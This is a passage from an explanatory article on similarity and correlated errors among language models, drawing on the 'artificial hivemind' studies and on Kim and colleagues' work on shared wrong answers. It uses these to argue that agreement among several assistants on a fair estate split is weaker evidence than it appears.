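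Pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8, the original paper's threshold for convergence. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same request. The shared request doesn't explain all of it, because the original answers exceeded the threshold two to three times as often as these pairs.

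The models' ideas were also similar. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, about 80 percent of the answers included a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be giving a common human answer. Models could favor an even split of $100 for the same reason.

Rewording the request reduced this concentration. With the original wording, the most common idea accounted for 48 percent of classifiable answers across twelve topics. Its share fell to about 34 percent when the prompt described the model as a poet who avoids clichés or asked it to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. More answers were also unclassifiable, so it is unclear whether the models produced more ideas overall.

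Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, and they point out that Jiang and colleagues did not compare the models' answers with people's. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (October 2026) later made that comparison in several languages. The average similarity was 0.657 between people, 0.750 between different models, and 0.857 between repeated answers from the same model.

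This supports a weaker version of the original claim. Models from different developers resemble one another more than people do, but asking a second model still gives more varied answers than asking the first one again. The figure for people comes from only about three writers per request, and chatbots' typical style could account for some of the gap between people and models. Writing metaphors and slogans is also very different from dividing an estate, where variety is not usually the aim.

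### Shared errors and independent witnesses

Agreement on correct answers is weak evidence of why models agree, since any two competent models will agree that 7 times 8 is 56. Shared mistakes are more informative. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| | 71 models (Helm) | 349 models (Hugging Face) |
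|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, when both were wrong (%) | 60 | 42 |
| Expected from random choices (%) | 33 | 13 |
| Added by having the same developer (points) | 2.2 | 6.6 |

Kim and colleagues found that models from different developers shared almost as many mistakes as models from the same one. They also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after controlling for developer. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

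Random choice is a low baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. If a question's official answer is wrong, good models that agree on the right answer will also appear to share an error. The results show that models' errors are not independent, but they don't show how much of the overlap comes from shared training.

Shared errors, whatever their cause, make agreement between models weaker evidence that their answer is right. Suppose two models each choose correctly between two answers 80 percent of the time. One model alone is right four times as often as it is wrong. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64 percent of cases and both wrong in 4 percent, so when they agree they are right 16 times as often as wrong. If the second model instead errs in 60 percent of the cases where the first one does, both are right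 in 72 percent of cases and both wrong in 12 percent, so when they agree they are right only 6 times as often as wrong.

For numerical judgments, such as the carer's share of an estate, there is a standard formula. If n models are equally accurate and the correlation between any two models' errors is r, averaging their answers is as informative as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a judgment more like deciding what someone deserves. Compared with human ratings, the errors of two average models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. At that level, five models are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and 20 are worth 1.5.

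The true correlation is probably lower, because Kim and colleagues subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings, so any mistake in the human rating looks like an error the models share. But even with a correlation of 0.4, five models would provide less evidence than two independent ones.

Agreement among models can have a large practical effect. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview, compared with around 20 percent when each firm used a randomly selected language model. Some of this difference would arise even if the models made no errors, because they would all rank poorly matched applicants low.

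Fairness questions have no answer key, so nobody can directly measure how correlated models' errors are on them. If three assistants recommend 60 percent for the carer, a fourth may well recommend the same. That helps the siblings if they only want a figure that both sides' assistants will support. But three matching answers are only slightly stronger evidence that 60 percent is fair than one answer would be.

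Matching answers deserve more trust if they still match when the prompt changes. The siblings could ask again with the story told from the brother's side, in the third person, and with the sister and brother exchanging roles. They could also change a fact that ought to matter, such as whether she nursed their mother for five years or five weeks. If the assistants recommend 60 percent in every version, their answers probably don't depend on her work at all, however closely they agree. None of these experiments made both kinds of change to a division in which one person had a stronger claim.
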